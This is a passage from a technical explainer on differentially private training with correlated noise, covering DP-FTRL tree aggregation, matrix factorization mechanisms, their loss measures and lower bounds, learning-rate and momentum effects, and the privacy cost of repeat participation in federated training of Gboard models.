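This replaces all the earlier noise with one new term. The noise in the step has twice the standard deviation of a single node's noise, but the resulting model has less noise than the previous one.

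Large steps like this make the model jump between rounds. Kairouz and colleagues smoothed the jumps with momentum. Their variant replaces $\tilde s_t$ in the FTRL formula with

$$v_t = \gamma v_{t-1} + \tilde s_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the model depends on a blend of recent totals, in which each total counts 10% less than the one after it. The change from $v_{t-1}$ to $v_t$ is $\gamma$ times the previous change plus the new noisy gradient, so this is the momentum commonly used in neural network training. It doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it only processes totals that are already noisy. In tests on three image-classification datasets, the momentum variant was always at least as accurate as the plain algorithm. The researchers conjecture that momentum helps by smoothing the noise, but they have no formal accuracy bound for the variant.

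### Using the rest of the tree

The plain method doesn't use some of the nodes. For example, the sum for rounds 3–4 does not appear in any row of the table, although the privacy calculation already accounts for its release. Honaker (2015) showed how to use such nodes to reduce the noise in *Efficient Use of Differentially Private Binary Trees*.

The tree contains three independent estimates of the sum of rounds 1 to 4: the node 1–4, the sum of the nodes 1–2 and 3–4, and the sum of the four single rounds. If each node's noise has variance 1, these estimates have variances 1, 2 and 4. The lowest-variance weighted average weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance. The weights are therefore $\tfrac47$, $\tfrac27$ and $\tfrac17$, and the average has variance $\tfrac47 \approx 0.57$. As the tree gets taller, the variance of the estimate at its root approaches one half.

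The same calculation gives a variance of $\tfrac23$ for the sum of rounds 5–6. The node for round 7 has no nodes below it, so its variance stays at 1. The noise variance in the total at round 7 therefore falls from 3 to about 2.24, with no change in the privacy guarantee.

Honaker's full method also uses nodes higher in the tree. For example, it can estimate the sum of rounds 1–4 by subtracting the noisy sum of rounds 5–8 from the root. In simulations where the true grand total was known, this cut the squared error of nodes near the top to about a quarter. A server cannot do this during training because the higher nodes include rounds that have not happened yet, so Kairouz and colleagues used only the nodes below. They also note that the server never has to store the whole tree. At round $t$ it needs at most $\log_2 t + 2$ vectors the size of the model, which is about 13 after 2,000 rounds.

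### Restarting the tree

Theorem 4.1 assumes that each user takes part only once, but most training runs use the same data several times. The simplest remedy is to start a new tree for each pass through the data (epoch). The final noise of each finished tree stays in the model, and the privacy losses of the trees add up.

The alternative is a single tree for the whole run, but then one user can contribute to the same node more than once. Suppose Ben takes part in rounds 1 and 4 of a four-round tree. He can change his two leaves and the two pair sums by up to $\zeta$ each, but he can change the root by up to $2\zeta$, which adds four times as much privacy loss as a change of $\zeta$. The total is $8/(2\sigma^2)$, compared with $6/(2\sigma^2)$ if his two updates had entered separate four-round trees. The first published version of the paper omitted this effect, and a later version corrected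 the error.

Restarting every few epochs is a compromise. Kairouz and colleagues give the noise multipliers needed to train for 100 epochs on the image dataset CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon \approx 23$, with 100 rounds per epoch. Here the guarantee protects single images. The last column below follows from their multipliers and the binary form of each tree's length, without Honaker's refinement:

| New tree | Noise multiplier | Standard deviation of the noise in the final total, in clipping norms |
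|---|---|---|
| Every epoch | 7 | 121 |
| Every 5 epochs | 8.5 | 93 |
| Every 20 epochs | 12 | 66 |
| Never | 32 | 72 |

By this measure, restarting every 20 epochs is best. In the experiments, however, restarting every five epochs gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, possibly because a smaller multiplier means less noise early in training. On EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, restarting every epoch worked best.

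The noise in a tree's final total depends on the round at which the tree stops. With larger batches, an epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 25 rounds. Since 25 has three ones in binary, the final total is the sum of three nodes. If the server adds seven imaginary rounds with zero updates before restarting, it completes a tree of 32 leaves, and the final total comes from a single node. With Honaker's refinement, completing the tree reduces the noise variance left in the model from 2.05 to 0.51 times that of a single node, but an update can now enter six nodes instead of five, which raises $\rho$ by 20%.

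### What the regret bound guarantees

The privacy theorem does not say whether the model learns anything useful. For that, Kairouz and colleagues bound the regret, which is the average loss of the models during training minus the average loss of a fixed model $\theta^*$ on the same data:

$$R = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \ell(\theta_t; d_t) - \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \ell(\theta^*; d_t).$$

Here $d_t$ is the data in round $t$, and $\theta^*$ can be any model, including the best one in hindsight. Suppose the loss is convex and every gradient has norm at most $\zeta$, so clipping has no effect. A convex loss lies above its tangents, which gives $\ell(\theta_t; d_t) - \ell(\theta^*; d_t) \le \langle g_t, \theta_t - \theta^*\rangle$, so it is enough to bound the right-hand side.

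Noise moves each model by at most $b/\lambda$ from where FTRL would have put it given the same gradients, where $b$ is the length of the largest noise vector in any running total. This adds at most $\zeta b/\lambda$ to the average loss. Together with the standard bound for FTRL without noise, the result is

$$R \le \frac{\zeta^2 + \zeta b}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{2n}\lVert\theta^*\rVert_2^2 .$$

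A large $\lambda$ dampens the noise but keeps the model close to its starting point. The best choice of $\lambda$ gives

$$R \le \zeta\,\lVert\theta^*\rVert_2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{b}{\zeta}\right)} .$$

For a model with $p$ weights, the tree keeps $b$ below $\sigma\zeta\sqrt{p\lceil\log_2 n\rceil\ln(n/\beta)}$ in every round with probability at least $1-\beta$. Setting $\sigma$ for $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy gives the bound in the paper's Theorem 5.1:

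$$R = O\left(\zeta\,\lVert\theta^*\rVert_2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\sqrt p\,\ln^2(1/\delta)\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon n}}\right)\right).$$

The $1/\sqrt n$ term is the regret FTRL would have without privacy, and the noise adds the other term. Both shrink to zero as $n$ grows, so over a long enough run the models do nearly as well on average as the best fixed model. This holds even if an adversary picks each round's data after seeing all the models so far.

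These formulas assume one gradient per round. With $m$ users per round, averaging divides the noise by $m$. For a convex model with the size and settings of the smallest Gboard models (2.4 million weights, a noise multiplier of 7 and 6,500 phones per round), noise would make the 95%-confidence bound over 2,000 rounds about 4.4 times as large as it would be without noise. With one user per round and the same multiplier, the factor would be about 340, so large cohorts are essential for a model of this size.

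If all the data come from one distribution, the excess loss of the averaged model on new data shrinks at the same rate. This was the best known rate for an algorithm that makes a single pass and does not need convexity for its privacy guarantee. It is still slower than the best achievable rate for convex losses, in which the privacy term is $\sqrt p/(\varepsilon n)$, without the outer square root. For least-squares problems, a variant with a second tree reaches that rate up to logarithmic factors. Kairouz and colleagues left open whether DP-FTRL can do so for all convex losses in one pass.

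None of these accuracy results covers Gboard's neural networks. A neural network's loss can curve below its tangents, so the inequality at the start of the argument can fail, and only experiments can show how accurate the model will be.

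## Matrix factorization: choosing how noise is correlated

The tree fixes in advance which noise later rounds cancel, but the privacy proof does not require that pattern. The server can instead describe the correlation with a matrix and search for the entries that leave the least noise in the running totals at a given level of privacy.

The idea comes from database research, where analysts wanted private answers to many overlapping counting queries at once. According to Pillutla and colleagues, two groups developed the general method independently, one calling it the "matrix mechanism" and the other the "factorization mechanism". Sergey Denisov and four colleagues applied it to DP-FTRL in 2022.

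### The general form

Let row $t$ of a matrix $X$ be the sum of the clipped updates from round $t$, so that $X$ has one row per round and one column per model weight. Let $A$ be the $n \times n$ matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. For three rounds,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 1&1&0\\ 1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Row $t$ of $AX$ is then the running total after round $t$. The server writes $A$ as a product $BC$ of two lower-triangular matrices, adds noise to $CX$, and multiplies the result by $B$:

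$$B(CX + \zeta Z) = AX + \zeta BZ = A\,(X + \zeta\, C^{-1} Z).$$

Here $\zeta$ is the clipping norm, and the entries of $Z$ are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise multiplier. The middle expression gives the noise in the running totals, $\zeta BZ$. The last gives the noise in each round's update, $\zeta C^{-1}Z$, which the training program has to generate.

If the entry of $C^{-1}$ in row $t$ and column $s$ is negative, round $t$ subtracts some of the noise $z_s$ (row $s$ of $Z$) that round $s$ added. The running total includes both rounds, so less of $z_s$ remains in it.

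In the simplest case, each round cancels a fraction $\lambda$ of the fresh noise from the round before. Round $t$ adds $z_t - \lambda z_{t-1}$, and the running total contains

$$z_t + (1-\lambda)(z_1 + \dots + z_{t-1}).$$

More cancellation leaves less old noise, but it also weakens privacy unless $Z$ contains more noise. The matching $C$ has the entry $\lambda^{t-s}$ in row $t$ and column $s$, so Anna's update from round 1 appears in every later row of $CX$, multiplied by another factor of $\lambda$ each round. A larger $\lambda$ makes her update shrink more slowly, so $Z$ must contain more noise to hide her.

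Suppose that a user takes part once, in round $s$. This changes row $s$ of $X$ by at most $\zeta$, and it changes $CX$ by at most $\zeta$ times the length of column $s$ of $C$. The sensitivity is therefore $\zeta \lVert C\rVert_{\text{col}}$, where $\lVert C\rVert_{\text{col}}$ is the length of the longest column, and the Gaussian mechanism gives

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert C\rVert_{\text{col}}^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

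for the whole run. A user who takes part repeatedly changes several rows at once, which makes the sensitivity larger and harder to calculate.

### Familiar methods as special cases

If $C$ is the identity matrix, $C^{-1}Z$ is $Z$, and each round gets independent noise. This is DP-SGD, or DP-FedAvg if the rows of $X$ are sums of users' updates. If $C = A$, the server adds fresh noise to every running total, and $\lVert C\rVert_{\text{col}}^2 = n$.

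For the tree, each row of $C$ stands for a block of rounds. With four rounds, the totals use only the blocks 1, 1–2, 3 and 1–4, so

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ -1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&-1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column of $C$ contains three ones, so $\rho = 3/(2\sigma^2)$, as in Kairouz and colleagues' theorem. The last row of $C^{-1}$ corresponds to round 4, which removes the noise on blocks 1–2 and 3 and adds one new term. The tree can only cancel a noise term completely or leave it unchanged, whereas a general $C^{-1}$ can cancel any fraction of it.

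### Updates that depend on earlier noise

The formula for $\rho$ treats $X$ as a fixed table, although later updates depend on earlier noisy models. As with the tree, this dependence causes no extra privacy loss. Pillutla and colleagues credit Denisov's group with proving this for any invertible lower-triangular $C$.

Because $C$ is lower triangular, row $t$ of $CX$ uses only rounds up to $t$, so the server can release the noisy sums one at a time. The sums released so far determine the models that later phones download, so once those sums are fixed, the next sum can differ only through Anna's update. The column length already accounts for every sum that contains her update.

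A non-triangular factorization can still be useful, because the server can convert it into a triangular one with the same noise distribution in the totals and the same privacy guarantee.

### MaxLoss and RmsLoss

To compare factorizations fairly, the server has to hold $\rho$ fixed, which sets $\sigma = \lVert C\rVert_{\text{col}}/\sqrt{2\rho}$. Let $B_t$ be row $t$ of $B$. The noise variance per weight in the total after round $t$ is then

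$$\zeta^2\sigma^2\lVert B_t\rVert^2 = \frac{\zeta^2}{2\rho}\,\lVert C\rVert_{\text{col}}^2\,\lVert B_t\rVert^2 .$$

The factor $\zeta^2/(2\rho)$ is the variance that would protect a single update released once, the same unit as in the earlier comparison of the tree with independent noise. The rest depends only on the factorization. Researchers summarise it over all rounds in two ways:

$$\text{MaxLoss} = \lVert C\rVert_{\text{col}} \max_t \lVert B_t\rVert, \qquad \text{RmsLoss} = \lVert C\rVert_{\text{col}} \sqrt{\frac1n \sum_{t=1}^n \lVert B_t\rVert^2}.$$

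MaxLoss and RmsLoss are each a sensitivity multiplied by a measure of error. MaxLoss gives the standard deviation of the noise in the noisiest running total, and RmsLoss gives the root-mean-square of the standard deviations over all running totals. Their squares are variances in the unit above. Multiplying $C$ by a constant changes neither loss, because $B$ is divided by the same constant.

In the simple scheme with 1,024 rounds, the worst-round variance is 1,024 units at both $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 31/32$, the squared length of the longest column is about 16.3 and that of the longest row of $B$ is about 2, so the worst-round variance is 32.5 units. Even this simple scheme has less noise in its worst round than the plain tree.

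### A worked example with four rounds

A better choice is to make both factors the square root of $A$, the lower-triangular matrix that gives $A$ when multiplied by itself:

$$B = C = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&1&0&0\\ \tfrac38&\tfrac12&1&0\\ \tfrac5{16}&\tfrac38&\tfrac12&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ -\tfrac12&1&0&0\\ -\tfrac18&-\tfrac12&1&0\\ -\tfrac1{16}&-\tfrac18&-\tfrac12&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

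As a check on one entry, the last row of $B$ times the first column of $C$ is $\tfrac5{16} + \tfrac38\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac38 + \tfrac5{16} = 1$, which matches the bottom-left entry of $A$.

The server adds $z_1$ in round 1, then subtracts $\tfrac12 z_1$, $\tfrac18 z_1$ and $\tfrac1{16} z_1$ in rounds 2, 3 and 4, which leaves $\tfrac5{16}z_1$ in the final total. It treats each later noise term in the same way, so the total contains $\tfrac5{16}z_1 + \tfrac38 z_2 + \tfrac12 z_3 + z_4$.

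The first column of $C$ has squared length $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac9{64} + \tfrac{25}{256} \approx 1.49$, and so does the last row of $B$. The worst-round variance is therefore $1.49^2 \approx 2.2$ units. The four methods compare as follows at the same level of privacy:

| Noise variance in the running total | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
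| Fresh noise on every total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Plain tree | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Square-root factorization | 1.49 | 1.86 | 2.07 | 2.21 |

Correlated noise makes the individual updates noisier than independent noise does. In round 4, the noise added to the update has a variance of about 1.89 units, compared with 1 for independent noise. Pillutla and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a 40-step simulation in which the true gradient is constant. Correlated noise raised the typical error in a single gradient from 1.10 to 1.70 but reduced the typical error in the running total from 6.02 to 2.34.

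### Longer runs and the lower bounds

The coefficients of the square root do not depend on the length of the run. The first is 1, and each later one follows from the one before:

$$c_t = \frac{2t-1}{2t}\,c_{t-1}.$$

For large $t$, the coefficients shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, so their squares shrink in proportion to $1/t$ and the sum of those squares grows logarithmically. The column and row lengths therefore grow very slowly.

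The table gives the squared losses for 1,024 rounds. The plain tree's figures follow from counting nodes, and Pillutla and colleagues calculated the rest.

| Method | Worst round | Average over rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 1,024 | 512 |
| Plain tree | 110 | 55 |
| Tree with Honaker's full method | 34.7 | 13.6 |
| Square-root factorization | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Square root with columns of equal length | 9.5 | 9.0 |
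| Best factorization found numerically | 8.7 | 8.7 |

In the plain tree, an update can enter 11 nodes and the total after round 1,023 sums ten, so that total has a variance of 11 × 10 = 110 units. This is also the variance of the tree's noisiest total in the 2,000-round run considered earlier, compared with about 12 units for the square-root factorization.

Kairouz and colleagues could not use Honaker's full method during training because it needs sums over future rounds. The conversion to triangular form lets the server generate noise with the same distribution as the noise the full method would leave in the totals, without using future updates. This requires much more memory than the plain tree.

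The first column of the square root is the longest, so the server sets the noise to protect a user who joins in round 1. A user who joins near the end then gets more protection than the guarantee requires. Rescaling every column of $C$ to the same length removes this surplus, so the server can use less noise overall.

Other factorizations cannot improve on these figures by much. For the best possible factorization of $A$, Pillutla and colleagues give the bounds

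$$\frac{\ln(2n+1)}{\pi} \;\le\; \text{MaxLoss} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{\ln n}{\pi}.$$

With 1,024 rounds, the lower bound is about 2.43, or 5.9 units of variance. The square-root factorization's MaxLoss is never more than 1 above the optimum, however long the run. This factorization is also the best of all lower-triangular factorizations in which every diagonal has a constant value, as in the example above. The plain tree's loss and the optimum both grow logarithmically, but the tree's loss grows about 4.5 times as fast, so over very long runs its noise variance approaches 20 times the lowest possible.

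RmsLoss has a similar limit. *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* proves a lower bound on it for any learning-rate schedule. With a constant rate, the bound is $\ln n/\pi$. For 1,024 rounds this is about 2.2, which squared gives 4.9 units of variance.

### Finding the best matrix

The numerical optimum in the table solves a convex problem, so any local minimum is also global. The convexity is not obvious from the definition of the losses. For example, $C$ and $-C$ have the same loss, but their average is the zero matrix, which has no inverse.

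The problem becomes convex when the unknown is $W = C^\top C$ instead of $C$. The diagonal entries of $W$ are the squared column lengths of $C$, so limiting the sensitivity just means fixing the diagonal. Since $B = AC^{-1}$, minimizing RmsLoss becomes

$$\min_{W}\; \operatorname{tr}\!\left(A^\top A\, W^{-1}\right) \quad\text{with } W_{tt} = 1 \text{ for every } t \text{ and } W \text{ positive definite}.$$

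The trace is a convex function of $W$, and the constraints define a convex set. After solving for $W$, the server factors it as $C^\top C$, where $C$ is lower triangular. The same approach works for MaxLoss, because the variance in each total is a convex function of $W$, and so is the largest of these variances.

With two rounds the problem has only one unknown, the off-diagonal entry $w$ of $W$. It equals the fraction of the first round's noise that the server cancels in the second round. The variances of the two totals are

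$$\frac{1}{1-w^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2}{1+w}.$$

Their average is lowest at $w = (3-\sqrt5)/2 \approx 0.38$, where it is 1.31 units, compared with 1.5 for independent noise. The larger of the two is lowest at $w = \tfrac12$, where both equal $\tfrac43$. So the server should cancel about 38% of the first round's noise to minimize RmsLoss, and 50% to minimize MaxLoss.

Solving the general problem takes time proportional to $n^3$, which limits it to runs of a few thousand rounds. BandMF and BLT, two designs that Google has used on phones, restrict the form of $C$ so that generating the noise takes fewer computing resources.

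In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) say it is an open problem which of the two losses better predicts how well a model learns. Other researchers have questioned whether either loss predicts this reliably.

### When the losses mislead

The theoretical case for RmsLoss rests on a bound on training error by Denisov's group, which for convex losses contains a noise term proportional to the step size times RmsLoss. *Gradient Descent with Linearly Correlated Noise* (Koloskova, McKenna and colleagues, 2023) shows that this bound can be much too loose. For independent noise, RmsLoss grows as $\sqrt n$, so with a constant step size the bound eventually becomes too large to be useful. Under the same assumptions, the actual error caused by the noise stays below a fixed limit however long training continues.

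The difference arises because gradient descent corrects some of the noise. If noise pushes the model away from a minimum, the next gradient pushes it back. The two losses measure only the noise in a running total of fixed updates, where no such correction happens.

Koloskova and colleagues also construct two factorizations with the same RmsLoss. Training converges with one and diverges with the other, so optimizing for RmsLoss alone could not distinguish them.

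They explain the effect of cancellation by comparing independent noise with the opposite extreme, in which each round removes all of the previous round's noise:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_t + z_t - z_{t-1}).$$

Let $\tilde\theta_t = \theta_t + \eta z_{t-1}$ be the model with its latest noise removed. Substituting gives $\tilde\theta_{t+1} = \tilde\theta_t - \eta g_t$, so $\tilde\theta$ follows ordinary gradient descent, except that each gradient is computed at $\theta_t$, which is displaced from $\tilde\theta_t$ by one round's noise. Noise no longer accumulates directly, and it does harm only when this displacement changes the gradient. But this is the case $C = A$, in which the noise needs $n$ times the variance, so cancelling all of the previous round's noise is not the best choice either.

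Existing proof techniques gave accurate error bounds for each extreme, but not for both at once. Koloskova and colleagues developed an analysis that covers the whole range, and used it to design new factorizations that matched or outperformed earlier ones in experiments. The analysis assumes exact gradients and no clipping, so it omits sources of error in federated training other than the added noise.

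### Proof that correlated noise trains better models

Less noise in the running totals does not by itself prove that the final model is better. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* analyses the final loss directly and proves that, for some simple problems, correlated noise gives a better model than independent noise.

The first problem is to estimate the mean of a stream of numbers between $-1$ and $1$. In each round the learner moves its estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the next number, with added noise. Any earlier error shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta$ per round. After a long run, the extra loss due to privacy noise is of order

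$$\frac{\eta}{\rho} \quad\text{for independent noise, and}\quad \frac{\eta^2 \ln^2(1/\eta)}{\rho} \quad\text{for the best correlated noise.}$$

The paper's formulas also give the exact ratio of the extra loss from the best correlated noise to that from independent noise. It is about 40% at $\eta = 0.1$, 9% at $\eta = 0.01$, and 1.6% at $\eta = 0.001$. Cancellation helps most when the learning rate is low, because the learner then corrects old noise slowly.

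The best coefficients for $C^{-1}$ are those of the square-root factorization, multiplied by $(1-\eta)^t$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the sequence $1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac18, -\tfrac1{16}$ becomes $1, -0.45, -0.10, -0.05$. The coefficients shrink because learning has already removed part of the old noise, so the server has less to cancel. With $\eta = 0$, the old noise doesn't fade and the coefficients stay the same.

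The second problem is linear regression with $d$ input variables, where the benefit of correlated noise depends on how the inputs vary. If they vary almost entirely along a few directions, the gradient is too weak in the other directions to correct the noise there. Independent noise then builds up in those directions and adds error proportional to $\eta d/\rho$. With suitable correlated noise, the added error is proportional to $\eta^2 d_{\text{eff}}/\rho$, up to a logarithmic factor. The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the total variance of the inputs divided by their variance along the strongest direction. It equals $d$ when the inputs vary equally in all directions and can be close to 1 when one direction dominates.

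The paper also proves that, for linear regression, no correlated noise of the kind it studies, with the same cancellation pattern in every round, can reduce the excess loss below the order of $\eta^2 d_{\text{eff}}/\rho$. The proposed noise is therefore optimal up to the logarithmic factor.

The main regression results apply to very long training runs without clipping, in which the learner sees each example once. Bounds for private training with clipping and a finite number of rounds show a similar improvement from $d$ to $d_{\text{eff}}$. For neural networks, the evidence is only experimental. The experiments used the same formula for the coefficients but replaced $\eta$ with a tunable number. On image and text classification, the resulting noise performed better than other methods that take little compute and was competitive with matrices that take $n^3$ time to optimize.

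### Learning-rate schedules

The matrix $A$ of ones describes training with a constant learning rate. Most training programs lower the rate as they go, so later updates, and the noise in them, move the model less. If $\chi_t$ is the rate in round $t$ as a fraction of the highest rate, the weights depend on the matrix

$$A_\chi = \begin{pmatrix} \chi_1&0&\cdots&0\\ \chi_1&\chi_2&\cdots&0\\ \vdots&\vdots&\ddots&\vdots\\ \chi_1&\chi_2&\cdots&\chi_n \end{pmatrix}.$$

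The server can still use noise designed for $A$ without affecting the privacy guarantee, because the learning rate only rescales updates that are already noisy. But that noise may no longer be the best choice. In the two-round example, halving the learning rate in the second round lowers the fraction $w$ that minimizes RmsLoss from 38% to 23%, because a smaller second step undoes less of the noise from the first.

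*Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* proposes a matrix $C$ that takes the learning rate schedule into account. $C$ is the square root of a matrix with $\chi_1, \chi_2, \dots$ down each column. If the rate decays exponentially, with each round's rate $\alpha$ times the previous one, each coefficient of $C$ is the ordinary square-root coefficient $c_t$ multiplied by $\alpha^t$.

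For exponential decay from 1 to a final rate $\beta$, MaxLoss under this design grows as $\ln(n/\ln(1/\beta))$, and the paper proves that no factorization can achieve a slower rate of growth. Noise designed for a constant learning rate gives

$$\sqrt{\ln n \cdot \ln\frac{n}{\ln(1/\beta)}}.$$

If $\beta$ stays fixed as runs get longer, both expressions grow as $\ln n$, so the theoretical advantage is modest. In numerical comparisons, the new design had the lowest MaxLoss, but its RmsLoss was higher than the constant-rate design's in many of the cases tested. It was better on both measures only when the learning rate fell far enough. In experiments on CIFAR-10 images and IMDB film reviews, accounting for the learning-rate schedule made private training more accurate.

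### Momentum can reverse the ranking

Momentum also changes how long noise affects the model, because each step repeats part of the one before. McMahan and colleagues use a momentum of 0.9 in their 2024 algorithm for Gboard, so 90% of the noise in one step carries over into the next.

Gupta and Viswanadha (2026), in *MOMENT-DP*, calculate the final loss that noise causes when the training loss is quadratic. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, the expected extra loss is

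$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\!\left[H\,G\,(K\otimes I)\,G^\top\right], \qquad K = (C^\top C)^{-1}.$$

$K$ describes how noise in different rounds is correlated, and $K \otimes I$ applies the same correlation to every weight. The matrix $G$ converts the noise from all rounds into the error in the final weights. $G$ depends on the curvature of the loss, the learning-rate schedule and the momentum, so the best $C$ depends on them too. The formula is exact for quadratic losses.

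One experiment compared pairs of noise designs on a large set of quadratic problems to test how well different scores predict which design gives the lower final loss. Ranking by RmsLoss was correct for 58% of pairs, barely better than guessing. Including the learning-rate schedule raised this to 61%. A score that included both the schedule and curvature, but assumed zero momentum, was correct for 76%.

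They then changed only the momentum in nine combinations of curvature and schedule, and the best design changed in seven of them. One comparison included NoiseCurve, a 2025 method that designs noise for the curvature of the loss and assumes zero momentum. NoiseCurve was the best design without momentum, but at every tested momentum of 0.5 or more, the ordinary design that minimizes noise in the running totals was best. Accounting for curvature while ignoring momentum can therefore lead to a worse choice than ignoring both.

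The reversal also occurred in private logistic regression, which included clipping and random batches. Without momentum, NoiseCurve ranked second of nine designs, with an excess loss of 0.00505 compared with 0.00497 for the best design. With momentum of 0.9 and a constant learning rate, it ranked last at 0.106, while the best design had 0.084.

Some of this effect may come from the size of the steps. Gupta and Viswanadha kept the learning rate fixed, although people who add momentum in practice normally lower it. At a fixed rate, momentum of 0.9 makes the total effect of each gradient about ten times as large. Even the best design had about 17 times as much excess loss with momentum as without it. NoiseCurve also came last under two schedules that lowered the rate during training, where losses were much smaller, so the reversal does not depend on a constant rate.

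The evidence for neural networks is inconclusive. Gupta and Viswanadha trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 100 steps under four optimizer settings, with five runs each. The best and worst designs differed in accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and there was no confirmed reversal.

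## Repeat participation: min separation and max participations

The formula $\rho = \lVert C\rVert_{\text{col}}^2/(2\sigma^2)$ applies only if each user takes part once, and Gboard rarely has enough phones for that. Training for 2,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round takes 13 million updates. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 4.21 million phones can contribute to the Spanish model for Spain, so each would have to take part about three times on average.

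Repeat participation always weakens privacy, usually more with correlated noise than with independent noise. Two limits reduce this loss. The min separation $b$ is the smallest allowed distance between two rounds in which the same user takes part, so with $b = 3$ a phone that joins round 1 can return in round 4 at the earliest. The max participations $k$ is the largest number of rounds any one user joins.

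### Why a second contribution costs more

Suppose Anna's phone sends the clipped update $u$ in round $s$ and the clipped update $v$ in round $t$. Let $c_s$ and $c_t$ be the corresponding columns of $C$. Her data then change $CX$ by $c_s u^\top + c_t v^\top$, and the squared length of this change is

$$\lVert c_s\rVert^2\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert c_t\rVert^2\lVert v\rVert^2 + 2\,\langle c_s, c_t\rangle\,\langle u, v\rangle .$$

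The last term comes from rows of $CX$ that contain both updates. With independent noise, $C$ is the identity matrix, so no row contains both and the term is zero. With correlated noise, her earlier update is usually still present in later rows, so the new one adds to it. The total is largest when both updates have length $\zeta$ and point in the same direction, and the privacy analysis has to assume this worst case.

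With the square-root factorization over 2,000 rounds, the squared sensitivity is about $28\zeta^2$ for a user who takes part five times at intervals of 400 rounds. Overlap accounts for about $11.6\zeta^2$ of this. To keep the same $\rho$, the server needs about eight times the noise variance it would need if the user took part once, whereas independent noise would need five times as much. Correlated noise is still far better overall, because the final running total has about 98 units of variance, compared with 10,000 for independent noise.

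### Participation patterns

A participation pattern $\pi$ is the set of rounds in which one user takes part. If $\Pi$ is the collection of patterns that the training system allows, the sensitivity is the worst case over all of them:

$$\mathrm{sens}(C)^2 = \zeta^2 \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{s,t \in \pi} (C^\top C)_{st} .$$

The entry of $C^\top C$ in row $s$ and column $t$ is $\langle c_s, c_t\rangle$, the inner product of columns $s$ and $t$ of $C$. The diagonal entries are the squared column lengths, and the off-diagonal entries measure the overlap between different columns.

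The formula is exact if none of the entries in the sum is negative, which is true of the tree and the square-root factorization. For other matrices, Pillutla and colleagues prove that the sum of the absolute values is an upper bound. The true sensitivity can be lower because a negative entry increases it most when the two updates point in opposite directions, and three updates cannot all point in opposite directions to one another.

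Correlated noise can improve on independent noise only if the participation patterns are limited in some way. If a user could join every round, independent noise would have the lowest possible MaxLoss, as Pillutla and colleagues also prove. Such a user could move the final total by $n\zeta$, so protecting them would require noise on that total with a standard deviation of at least $n\sigma\zeta$, which independent noise already achieves.

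The simplest limit is to use each user's data once, but this requires a very large population or a short run. In a data centre, a training program can instead use *cyclic* participation. It divides the data into $b$ fixed batches and goes through them in the same order in each of $k$ epochs. A record from batch 2 then appears in rounds $2, 2+b, 2+2b, \ldots, 2+(k-1)b$, so only $b$ participation patterns are possible.

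Many training programs reshuffle the data before every epoch, which breaks the cyclic pattern because a record can come last in one epoch and first in the next. Pillutla and colleagues consider it an open question whether a tight sensitivity bound exists for this case.

Phones cannot follow a fixed cycle either, since each would have to be charging and online for one particular round. *Min-separation* participation only requires a phone to wait at least $b$ rounds before it returns and to join at most $k$ rounds in total. Every cyclic pattern satisfies this rule, but so do many others. With 2,000 rounds, a min separation of 400 and five participations, there are 400 cyclic patterns and about 87 billion min-separation patterns. Checking all of these one by one is impractical, so researchers look for matrices whose worst pattern is easy to find.

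### A worked example with six rounds

Take six rounds with $b = 3$ and $k = 2$, and let each round cancel half of the fresh noise from the round before. The entry of $C$ in row $t$ and column $s$ is then $(\tfrac12)^{t-s}$ on and below the diagonal. If Anna takes part in rounds 1 and 4, her two updates can change the rows of $CX$ by the following amounts, in units of $\zeta$:

| Row of $CX$ | Update from round 1 | Update from round 4 | Total |
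|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.281 |

The squares of the totals add up to 2.97, compared with 2.65 if the two updates had not overlapped. The overlap is larger with the square-root factorization because its entries shrink more slowly. The same two participations then give 4.10, compared with 3.01 without overlap.

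The min-separation rule allows six pairs of rounds:

| Rounds | Also a cyclic pattern? | Squared change in $CX$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | yes | 2.97 |
| 2 and 5 | yes | 2.89 |
| 1 and 5 | no | 2.74 |
| 3 and 6 | yes | 2.58 |
| 2 and 6 | no | 2.46 |
| 1 and 6 | no | 2.40 |

A user who takes part only once changes $CX$ by at most 1.33, measured the same way. The worst pair is the same under both rules, so min separation gives phones more freedom without weakening privacy in this case.

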